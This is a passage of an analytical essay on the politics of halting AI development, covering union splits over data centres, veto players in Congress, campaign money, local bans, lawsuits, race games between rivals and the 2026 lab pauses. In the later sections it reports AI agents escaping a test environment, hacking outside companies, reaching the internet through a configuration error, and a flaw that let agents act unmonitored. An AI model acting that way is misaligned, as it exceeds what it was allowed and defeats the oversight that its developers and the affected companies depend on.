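| Flight attendants | Wants a slowdown, has not endorsed the bill | Bloomberg Law |
| Teachers (American Federation of Teachers) | Wants safeguards, does not support a moratorium | Bloomberg Law |
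| Teamsters (lorry drivers and others) | Wants a human safety operator in driverless vehicles | Bomey |
| AFL-CIO | Wants union labour on data centres and rules for AI at work | Bloomberg Law |

Workers' positions on AI seem to depend more on what they expect it to do to their occupation than on whether they are blue-collar or white-collar, the divide Jacobin describes. That divide is only roughly right, since the Teamsters are blue-collar and want limits on AI, while the teachers are white-collar and have declined to back a moratorium. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre in Buffalo, tells Bomey, "One loses, the other might gain." Both camps use the phrase "false choice". The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, has applied it to the conflict over data centres while taking a middle course between her members, and the AAUP, which endorses the moratorium, rejects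 such a choice between jobs and democratic control.

Olson's theory explains why the trades can speak so forcefully. Their unions have long offered members training and introductions to employers that workers can't get by staying outside. Todd Vachon, a labour researcher at Rutgers University, tells Bloomberg Law that construction workers count on their union to connect them to jobs and live on unemployment pay when there is no construction. AI companies now supply much of the construction work and have agreed to help pay for apprenticeships. Some of the country's best-organised workers therefore belong to unions that depend partly on AI's growth.

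The split also keeps unions with no stake in construction from speaking out. Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers, told reporters that her union was deferring to the AFL-CIO for now. Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) quotes the federation's June resolution as accepting "responsible data center growth". By the earlier arithmetic, the roughly 12 million members outside the building trades would still be a large enough bloc to gain from campaigning for a halt, if they all wanted one, but they would have to organise the campaign without the federation.

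Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, gives a different reason for not refusing the work. If his union declined to build data centres, he tells Levy, they "would still be getting built". Olson's lone campaigner reasons the same way, but members of McManus's union work on more than 90 per cent of American data-centre projects, by the union's own survey. Companies could look for non-union pipefitters, or move to states with weaker unions, as one electricians' official has warned, but either would take time. McManus may well be right that a boycott would eventually fail, but he can't know that it would change nothing. His union is also gaining record numbers of members from the boom.

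Some construction workers are less enthusiastic about data centres than their union leaders are. Labor Notes interviewed members of nine union branches that build data centres, and many worried about their electricity bills or their unions becoming hated locally. Two used false names because their officers discourage public criticism. In the Portside article, Stephen Lerner, a union organiser for 50 years, argues that a boom concentrated on giant projects will weaken the trades when it ends. He cites the building of the Washington Metro in the 1970s and 1980s, which drew union workers away from ordinary construction and left that work to non-union firms.

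Labor Notes reports that a few senior officers in the building trades have begun to compromise. But even if unions fully reconciled, they would unite around limits on data centres rather than a halt to AI progress.

### Letting automation do the uniting

If unions are divided because AI hurts some workers and not yet others, they might unite once it hurts nearly everyone at once. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) build a strategy on this idea in *Automation and its Discontents*. They want a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research because they fear that such AI could destroy humanity. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested letting AI accidents happen and using the alarm to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies could pass off a small accident as a fixable fault, that a huge one might come too late to help, and that there may be no accidents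 before a catastrophe. Mass unemployment would be harder for companies to explain away.

Whether workers act together depends on how quickly AI takes their jobs. If it happened suddenly, displaced workers would need time to search and retrain, and many might not bother to retrain if they expected AI to take the next job too. Workers in many countries would see that they had lost their jobs for the same reason. Their unions could then jointly press governments for an enforceable global ban, perhaps with the support of small businesses that AI also threatened. If job losses came gradually, new sectors would absorb some workers and governments would buy off others with modest concessions. The rest might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills.

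They conclude that people who want a ban might do well, in the short run, to let automation run ahead and to oppose measures that soften its impact, such as job protections, taxes on the use of AI and a universal basic income. Their reason is that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion".

The first of the three objections they consider is that it is wrong to let people suffer for an uncertain future benefit. They admit that the strategy is ethically dubious, but reply that society already lets firms replace workers with machines because automation has made nearly everyone richer in the long run. This defence fits poorly with their aim, since a ban would cut off the later gains that are supposed to justify the earlier losses. Firms that lay off workers also don't normally campaign to keep unemployment pay low so that those workers stay angry.

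The next objection is that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian rule. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that it might, and that an authoritarian government would be less likely to cooperate on a ban. They add that educated people without jobs might be readier to misuse AI, and that instability could make nuclear war more likely. They reply that slowing automation would be no safer. They doubt that anyone could build a coalition against AI before workers felt threatened. And if governments banned the use of AI while research continued, they argue, more powerful systems would accumulate and all be released at once when the ban failed. They also think there is room to speed up automation now, because businesses have adopted AI slowly. But if adoption is slow, workers are already experiencing gradual automation, which Sterri and Skjelbred themselves say divides people. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson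 and his colleagues supports this, since it found job losses among young workers but not among their older colleagues. The strategy needs a shock that is large enough to unite workers but doesn't destroy democracy, and nobody can control how large the shock will be.

Widespread automation might also come too late to prompt people to act together. A laboratory can build a dangerous model long before offices and factories have reorganised around AI. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will keep paying for better models only if the current ones make money, so widespread automation should come before the most dangerous systems. This is plausible if investors insist on early profits, but they could also fund years of losses in the hope of owning the system that does everyone's work.

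Park and Tegmark give the opposite advice. They warn that people who commit to acting only after clear signs of harm will probably miss their chance, and they praise Hollywood's writers, who went on strike in 2023 while studios still needed them and won limits on the use of AI. Both papers hold that workers unite when they see a shared threat, but they disagree about whether warnings can make workers see it. So far, warnings have not been enough to bring the electricians and the nurses together.

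Even a sudden shock might not unite workers. Faster automation would require more data centres, so members of construction unions would probably have the most work just when other unions were most desperate. Sterri and Skjelbred also offer little evidence that workers would unite across borders. Their main historical example is the Luddites, who lost and whose movement never spread beyond England.

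Unions would also be unlikely to trust allies who had cheered on the loss of their members' jobs, so Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some campaigners speed up automation while others befriend the unions. They concede that the plan, which they have published in an academic journal, might defeat itself if it became publicly known.

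## Veto points: who can block a halt, and who can block AI

Even if the unions settled their differences over data centres and millions of people paid their $50, they would still need a law. Several people could block it, and the argument's fourth premise is that at least one of them will.

The political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), calls a person or body a veto player if policy cannot change without its agreement. Ordinary American legislation involves three: the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis argued that the more veto players a country has, and the further apart their views, the harder it is to change the status quo, meaning whatever happens if nobody makes a new decision.

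Ellen Immergut's *Health Politics* (1992) looks at veto points, the stages at which opponents can stop a proposal. She asked why Sweden got further with public health insurance than France or Switzerland, although doctors in all three countries objected. The results differed because the doctors had different opportunities to block legislation, not because some were better organised. Swiss opponents could collect signatures and force a referendum. French doctors had allies in a parliament with unstable majorities, until the constitution of 1958 let de Gaulle's government act by decree. Swedish cabinets had dependable majorities, so doctors there had no such opportunity. By the same reasoning, an AI company's power to block a halt depends on its money and on the number of stages at which it can block one.

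### A scale from 0 to 10

Possible limits on AI development can be placed on a scale from 0, meaning no limits (roughly the status quo), to 10, a full halt. Suppose the House's median member wants a 6. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so supporters of a limit have to win over the sixtieth most willing senator, who wants a 3. The president wants a 0.5. These three preferences are invented.

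Each accepts a limit only if it is closer to what they want than the status quo of 0 is. The senator who wants a 3 is 3 away from 0, so she accepts anything below 6.

| | Wants | Accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House median | 6 | any limit on the scale |
| Senate's sixtieth vote | 3 | anything below 6 |
| President | 0.5 | anything below 1 |

A bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so nothing above 1 passes. Both chambers would accept anything the president would sign, so only his view matters, and an election that moved the House from 6 to 9 would not change the outcome. Tsebelis calls veto players in the chambers' position "absorbed".

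Congress can override a presidential veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the least willing member needed for an override wants a 2, he accepts anything below 4, so the ceiling rises from 1 to 4. Electing a president who wanted a 4 would raise the ceiling to 6, the limit set by the sixtieth senator.

Real politicians also trade votes across subjects, and supporters of a limit can attach it to something the president badly needs. If he would rather accept a limit of 3 than go without a defence budget, he will sign a defence bill that contains that limit.

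### The same people with a different default

If a halt is already in force and everyone's views are the same as before, policy stays at 10 unless Congress and the president agree on something else. The president would sign anything looser. The House median, who wants a 6, accepts anything between 2 and 10. Loosening the halt also takes 60 senators, but this time the senators least keen on limits are the first to support the change, so the deciding vote belongs to a keener senator. If she wants a 7, she accepts anything between 4 and 10.

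The House could then propose a 6, its preferred policy, and everyone would agree to it. Because veto points protect whichever policy applies when people fail to agree, the same politicians with the same opinions end up at 1 or below if continued development is the default, and at 4 or above if a halt is.

How a halt ends therefore matters as much as how strict it is. Sanders's data-centre moratorium, S. 4214 in the U.S. Senate, would end only when Congress passed new AI laws, so a deadlocked Congress would leave it in force. A pause with a fixed end, like the six months that the 2023 open letter asked for, would lapse unless its supporters won over every veto player again.

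But the president who wants a 0.5 can block the new default, so its supporters need a different president, a judge, or a decision on which the default already favours the objectors.

### Congress after the midterms

The Sanders and Casar bill is close to 10 on this scale. Besides the limit of 10²⁵ operations, it would ban systems with what Roll Call describes as "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter. Scripps News reports that a company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction.

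In November the Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, were both in committee, according to Landes. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. The committees will be friendlier then, because Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The sponsors had said the bill should be a top priority if that happened, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

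That removes some veto points. In the old Congress, Republican leaders could stop a bill by never scheduling it. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties urged the leadership in September to speed up AI bills. From January, Democratic chairs will decide which bills get a hearing.

The vote counts remain a problem. NBC projected that Democrats would win at least 255 House seats, according to NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) gave them and their allies 54 Senate seats on 4 November, with two races undecided. On those figures, and if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need this much Republican help:

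| | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the House | 218 | 255 | none |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 255 | 35 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 | 13 |

Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would probably not win every Democrat's vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and several of the new members campaigned on data centres and electricity bills rather than on superintelligence.

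Trump promised on election night to veto the Democrats' legislation, according to Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". A position of 0.5 is still fairer than 0, because in June he signed an order that lets developers volunteer to show the government their models before release.

Milder bills have a better chance, but they can stall too. The AI Kill Switch Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit to government testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action on Hawley's bill after it was referred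 to committee on the day he introduced it, and only one of that committee's 28 members had cosponsored it.

AI companies face the same obstacles when they want a new law. States have been writing their own AI rules, and the industry would like Congress to stop them. In July 2025 senators struck a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and another attempt later that year also failed. NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition. A separate House bill, H.R. 5388, would temporarily block certain state laws. Plural Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) shows that the House referred it to 12 committees, any of which could stall it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not repeal them himself.

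### What the campaign money bought

AI investors tried to elect friendlier veto players, mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each.

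The network's own totals are larger than those in election filings. It says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million. In June, WYSU (2026) reported that OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, had used federal filings to put the amount raised at more than $75 million. Part of the gap may be money held by the network's nonprofit arm, which can run issue ads without naming its donors.

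A rival network, Public First, spent money on candidates who favour stricter rules. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million, reportedly on condition that none of it be spent on elections. So this was partly a fight between AI companies, at least one of which was funding advocacy for more regulation.

According to an analysis of election filings that The Intercept published on 29 October, summarised in the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, when parties choose their candidates, and then largely stopped. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank, while Public First had spent $1.1 million.

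Their most expensive race was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against its first target, Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent about $13.2 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39. The industry's side could claim the win, though it had been outspent, and Lasher had the governor's endorsement and $10 million from a committee backed by Michael Bloomberg. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores, because they let him run as the candidate the AI industry feared.

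Elsewhere both networks mostly picked likely winners. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, Leading the Future had backed 26 candidates whose primaries were over by the summer, and 25 of them had won. Every candidate backed by Public First except Bores had also won. In November, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican, lost a seat her party had expected to keep, despite Leading the Future's spending.

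Money still matters. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Elon Musk alone spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, though much of that had little to do with AI. Blocking a halt also takes fewer votes than passing one. Supporters must win a House majority, 60 senators and the president. Opponents of a halt can block it with a House majority, with 41 senators, or with the president and the 34 senators needed to sustain his veto.

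### Vetoes over land, power and permits

For a data centre, by contrast, inaction gives objectors what they want, because a company cannot build one without planning permission and a connection to the power grid.

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The widely quoted figure of 33 is from the morning after the vote, when six more were on course to pass, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approves large industrial projects. Residents' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their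 allies outspent the local citizen campaigns by about 100 to 1.

Some of the places that voted for limits are working-class towns with a long history of unwanted industry. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have fought for years against pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80 per cent voted for restrictions. These voters had far more influence over a building in their town than over the Senate.

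A single town can only keep a data centre out of that town, however. Suppose that a developer needs four approvals at any one site, for land, power, water and state permits, and has a 50 per cent chance of getting each of the first three and 40 per cent for the last. The chance of getting all four is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05

or one in twenty, which looks like a very effective set of vetoes. But if the developer can try 100 such sites, the chance that at least one says yes is

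1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

A national halt has to clear every hurdle at the national level, while a data centre can be built in any one place that approves it. This advantage is smaller than it seems because towns don't decide independently. People in different counties read the same stories about electricity bills, and many may refuse for the same reason. A state-wide suspension of approvals, like those five states have adopted, removes hundreds of possible sites at once.

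Many of the November measures are also narrow. Some last only 180 days. The most common type caps a site's electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, a cluster of 10,000 chips needs 15 megawatts. That is within the cap, and the cluster could train a model past the Sanders and Casar limit in about a month. Developers who already hold final permission can often build under the old rules. The National Law Review notes that owners of existing data centres could benefit, because they will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

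Some towns have made their limits on data centres hard to undo. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it, so a future council that wants the tax revenue will have to persuade voters.

State legislatures are a greater threat to these bans. In November 2014 voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid. The following May the state took away cities' power to ban it, and in June Denton's council repealed the ban. A state that wants data centres could likewise take away its towns' power to ban them, though after November its legislators would be taking a political risk.

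### Asking a judge for a freeze

A court could order a halt to AI development without the president's support. In November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company in San Francisco. Common Dreams reports that they want the court to stop these companies from developing and releasing new models until guardrails are in place. Only two months earlier, the Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar ban, saying a more measured approach was necessary.

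The groups argue that the companies are causing a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as health or safety. Their evidence includes incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control and the companies' own warnings that AI could kill everyone. A chief executive who has given that warning in public would find it awkward to tell a judge that the danger is speculative.

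The companies still have good arguments. Under California law, a private party can sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury, different from everyone else's, and it is not obvious what that injury would be when the harm threatens all of humanity. A judge may also doubt that a court should settle national policy on AI. These cases can be very slow. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000. It and the other local governments that joined the suit settled in 2019 for $305 million, long after the federal government had banned the paint from homes.

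If a judge did order a freeze, the companies would then have to persuade an appeal court to suspend it or Congress to pass a law overriding it, and 41 senators could block the bill.

### The investors' veto

Investors have no vote on a bill, but their decisions can pressure politicians to drop it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how in *The Market as Prison* (1982). Governments depend on businesses to invest and hire, and voters blame governments when businesses don't. If a law makes investment less profitable, businesses invest less, people lose their jobs and politicians back down. This can happen even if no business threatens the government or intends to influence policy.

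Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested this argument with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) and found it only partly right. Take an owner who has $100 of profit. She can spend it now, or invest it and spend $110 next year. If the government takes 30 per cent of whatever owners spend, she can have $70 now or $77 next year. Waiting still gains her 10 per cent, so she invests as much as before. But if the tax is due to start next year, she can have $100 now or $77 later, so she spends it now.

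So a government can tax owners heavily without reducing their investment, if the tax is already in force and falls on the money they take out of their firms. Investment does fall while owners wait for the tax to take effect. This supports continuing AI development and sharing the gains, provided the government can get through the transition.

A halt is harder to design around, because it removes the investment itself. Suppose that a data centre costs $10 billion and will earn $12 billion if AI keeps improving, but only $6 billion if a halt leaves it running today's models. With h as the chance of a halt, its expected earnings in billions are

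12 × (1 − h) + 6 × h = 12 − 6h

which is less than its cost once h is above one third. Investors would stop building before Congress had passed anything.

For a supporter of a halt, though, that is partly a success. Lindblom's punishment works because governments want the investment that businesses withhold, and here the government would be trying to stop some of it. A president would worry instead about the side effects, such as falling share prices, idle construction workers and lower tax receipts. How bad these would be depends on how much of the money went to other uses.

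The investors' veto also has limits. In early 2020 American share prices fell by about a third in five weeks, and governments closed shops and offices anyway because they feared the virus more. Investors also disagree with each other, as the two campaign networks showed. And they can threaten to withdraw money only while they still have it invested. After a crash, halting AI would cost much less, because investors would already have left. On the day of The Intercept's analysis, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses.

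### A country with fewer vetoes

Britain has few formal vetoes, so a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass nearly any law. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, and no court can strike down an Act of Parliament.

In November 2001 the High Court in London ruled that British law did not cover embryos made by cloning. Within a week the government introduced a bill to ban placing one in a woman's womb, and it became law less than three weeks after the ruling. The American House of Representatives voted to ban human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, and President George W. Bush wanted to sign a ban. Hardly any senators favoured cloning babies, but they split over whether scientists should be allowed to clone embryos for research, and neither bill passed the Senate. The United States still has no federal ban.

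A British cabinet that wanted to halt AI could probably do so quickly. The law would cover Google DeepMind's laboratories in London, although Google could move the work to California. But if the cabinet didn't want a halt, it could ignore a large movement for years, because no other body could overrule it. Fewer veto points make policy easier to change, which helps supporters of a halt only if the cabinet agrees with them.

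The next cabinet could also undo a halt. The government suspended fracking in England in November 2019. Liz Truss, who became prime minister in September 2022, lifted the suspension on 22 September and announced large tax cuts the next day. Investors sold the pound and British government bonds. She had to abandon most of the cuts and announced her resignation on 20 October. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the suspension within days of taking office.

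## Halting while rivals continue

Even if a country gets a halt past every veto player, its laws apply only within its borders. The other half of the argument's fourth premise is that a society may agree at home but be unable to halt AI because its rivals keep building it.

A national law would at least stop rivals within the country together. OpenAI's managers may fear that pausing would send their customers to Anthropic, but not if one law stopped both companies on the same day. For the United States, the main remaining rival would be China.

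### Two versions of the race

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple model of the problem. Two sides, A and B, each decide whether to halt or race. Each gets 3 if both halt, 1 if both race, and 0 if it halts while the other races. This leaves open how much a side gets by racing while the other halts.

In the *prize game*, a player that races alone scores 4, because it gains a lasting economic and military advantage. A's result comes first in each cell.

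| | B halts | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B halts, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a side certain that the other would halt would still do better by racing.

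In the *shared-danger game*, racing alone pays only 2, because whatever one side builds might escape its control and harm both.

| | B halts | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does best to halt if the other halts, so a joint halt holds once each trusts the other. But racing is still the best response to a rival that races, so two sides that fear each other can get stuck racing, with a payoff of 1 each. If p is the chance that B halts, A's expected payoff is 3p from halting and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so halting is better for A when p is above one half.

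The more racing alone pays, the more trust a halt needs. If it pays r, A should halt only when

p > 1 ÷ (4 − r)

If racing alone is worth r = 2.5, A needs to see at least a two-in-three chance that B will halt before halting is worthwhile. At r = 2.9 the chance must be at least 91 per cent, and from 3 upwards no amount of trust is enough. If a side values winning at 4 and a catastrophe at 0, and the other payoffs stay the same, it would have to put the chance of catastrophe above one in four before racing alone became worth less than 3.

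The more rivals A faces, the more confident it must be that each will halt. If one racer is enough to spoil the halt and A faces five rivals who decide independently, A should halt only if each is at least 87 per cent likely to do so.

Both sides also need to believe they are in the shared-danger game. If Washington believes it is in the prize game, it races, and Beijing, expecting that, races too, even if it believes it is in the shared-danger game. Trump expressed the prize-game view when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

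Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people too readily assume they are in an arms race, and that winning is worth little if the AI you build kills you. She also thought that coordination seldom requires a world government or a universal treaty, since people often stop doing something because others around them think it reckless. Such coordination is much easier in the shared-danger game, where a side that shares the fear has no reason to cheat.

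### Checking that a rival has stopped

Inspection can hold a halt together even in the prize game, provided the sides meet repeatedly. Suppose they play it every month for a year. Halting throughout gives each side 36. A side that cheats gets 4 a month until the other notices, after which both race and get 1 a month. If the other side takes three months to notice, the cheat ends the year with

4 × 3 + 1 × 9 = 21

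Cheating beats halting only if it goes unnoticed for more than eight months. This calculation leaves out the most worrying possibility with AI, which is that a cheat could build something decisive in those three months and stop caring about the remaining nine.

Whether rivals can ban an activity has depended in the past on whether they can detect violations. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect tests from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from small earthquakes, because they could not agree on inspections.

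Large AI data centres are easy to find because they need a lot of power and cooling. Inspectors could in principle also count the most advanced chips, since very few firms can make them. But a cluster small enough to fit under a typical town's power cap could exceed the Sanders and Casar limit in about a month, so inspectors would have to check fairly small sites often. They would also have no way to detect a researcher's knowledge of a better training method.

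Even a willing company is hard to check, and a Chinese military laboratory would disclose much less. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that assess AI for safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 as a pilot. They found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

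### What the companies did in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone. Since 2023 its policy had been not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied stopping if they didn't. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

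Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company relax its strict safeguards if a competitor was not matching them, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the policy research centre GovAI. Since February, Anthropic has instead started with looser safeguards, which it will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

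In the shared-danger game, two companies that both followed the old rule would stay strict from the start and get 3 each, while two that both followed the new rule would wait for each other and get 1 each. Anthropic could reply that it never had a partner following the old rule, and that a company that halts alone gets 0.

Williams and Freund came to accept the new policy, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still feared that rivals would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, since 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely regard the new policy as a broken commitment.

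The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause. Any halt, including one required by law, would give developers the same reason if it relied on them to report how capable their models were.

Employees of AI companies then published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers a few days later. According to SmarterX, a consultancy, they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and both OpenAI and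 Anthropic officially backed the statement.

Nobody stopped work as a result, and the signers hadn't asked anyone to. They said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) interpreted as a prisoner's dilemma. But the complaint fits the shared-danger game equally well, because halting alone is the worst result in both. The two games differ in whether a laboratory would keep racing if it knew that all the others had stopped. Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", as someone in the shared-danger game would. Anthropic's policy is a more formal example, with commitments that apply when the company can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

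Anthropic's fears about China complicate this. Willison recounts that in the same week as the statement, Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's. Someone can believe that a race among American companies is a shared danger and still believe that losing to Beijing would be worse.

OpenAI's summer pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it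 paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued throughout the longer hold.

OpenAI alone decided to start and end that pause. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it too had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, but it was dealing with break-ins by its own models at outside organisations.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside each laboratory, then coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators are the easiest of the three steps for a company to take alone, and they help build the trust that the other two need. Industry coordination is riskier at home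 because the companies already face antitrust suits. The White House accord of 29 September did not include industry coordination.

OpenAI paused again that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models and lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks, the longest delay any of these companies has announced for such a run in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still described the company as pacing its work and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Yet OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by December, and Anthropic and Google released new flagships in November.

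OpenAI tied both of its pauses to its own safeguards and resumed once it was satisfied with them, whatever its competitors were doing. The pauses are therefore poor evidence about either game, because a laboratory whose agents hack other companies has good reason to stop and fix its defences even if every rival continues. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the August slowdown might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of cyber risk. OpenAI describes the sacrifices its security work required, including delays to its research, as great. But it remained among the leading laboratories, so stopping alone, at least for a few weeks, seems to fall well short of ruining a laboratory.

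### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, and AI was on the agenda at least twice. At the White House in September, they agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

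Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Requiring human involvement limits how AI is deployed, but neither side agreed to build less capable systems.

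Trump ruled that out the same day. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that he told the Asia-Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," using his preferred abbreviation for superintelligence. In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good". Xi has been promoting open AI models and shared international rules, which would suit a country trying to catch up, though he may also sincerely believe in them.

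Washington has meanwhile preferred to hold China back rather than trust it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent told CNBC that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own advanced chips.

If he is right, a halt would be safer for America than the race tables imply. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, so its payoff for halting alone is well above 0. Only a long or permanent halt would erase the lead. Other Americans are less sure there is a lead, and Axios reports a fear that Chinese models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap.

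The same lead makes it harder to persuade China to accept a joint halt. The tables give each side a payoff of 3 for one, but a halt that freezes today's ranking might be worth rather less to the country behind. China might well ask for something in exchange, such as access to chips, which the Commerce Department has just made harder to get.

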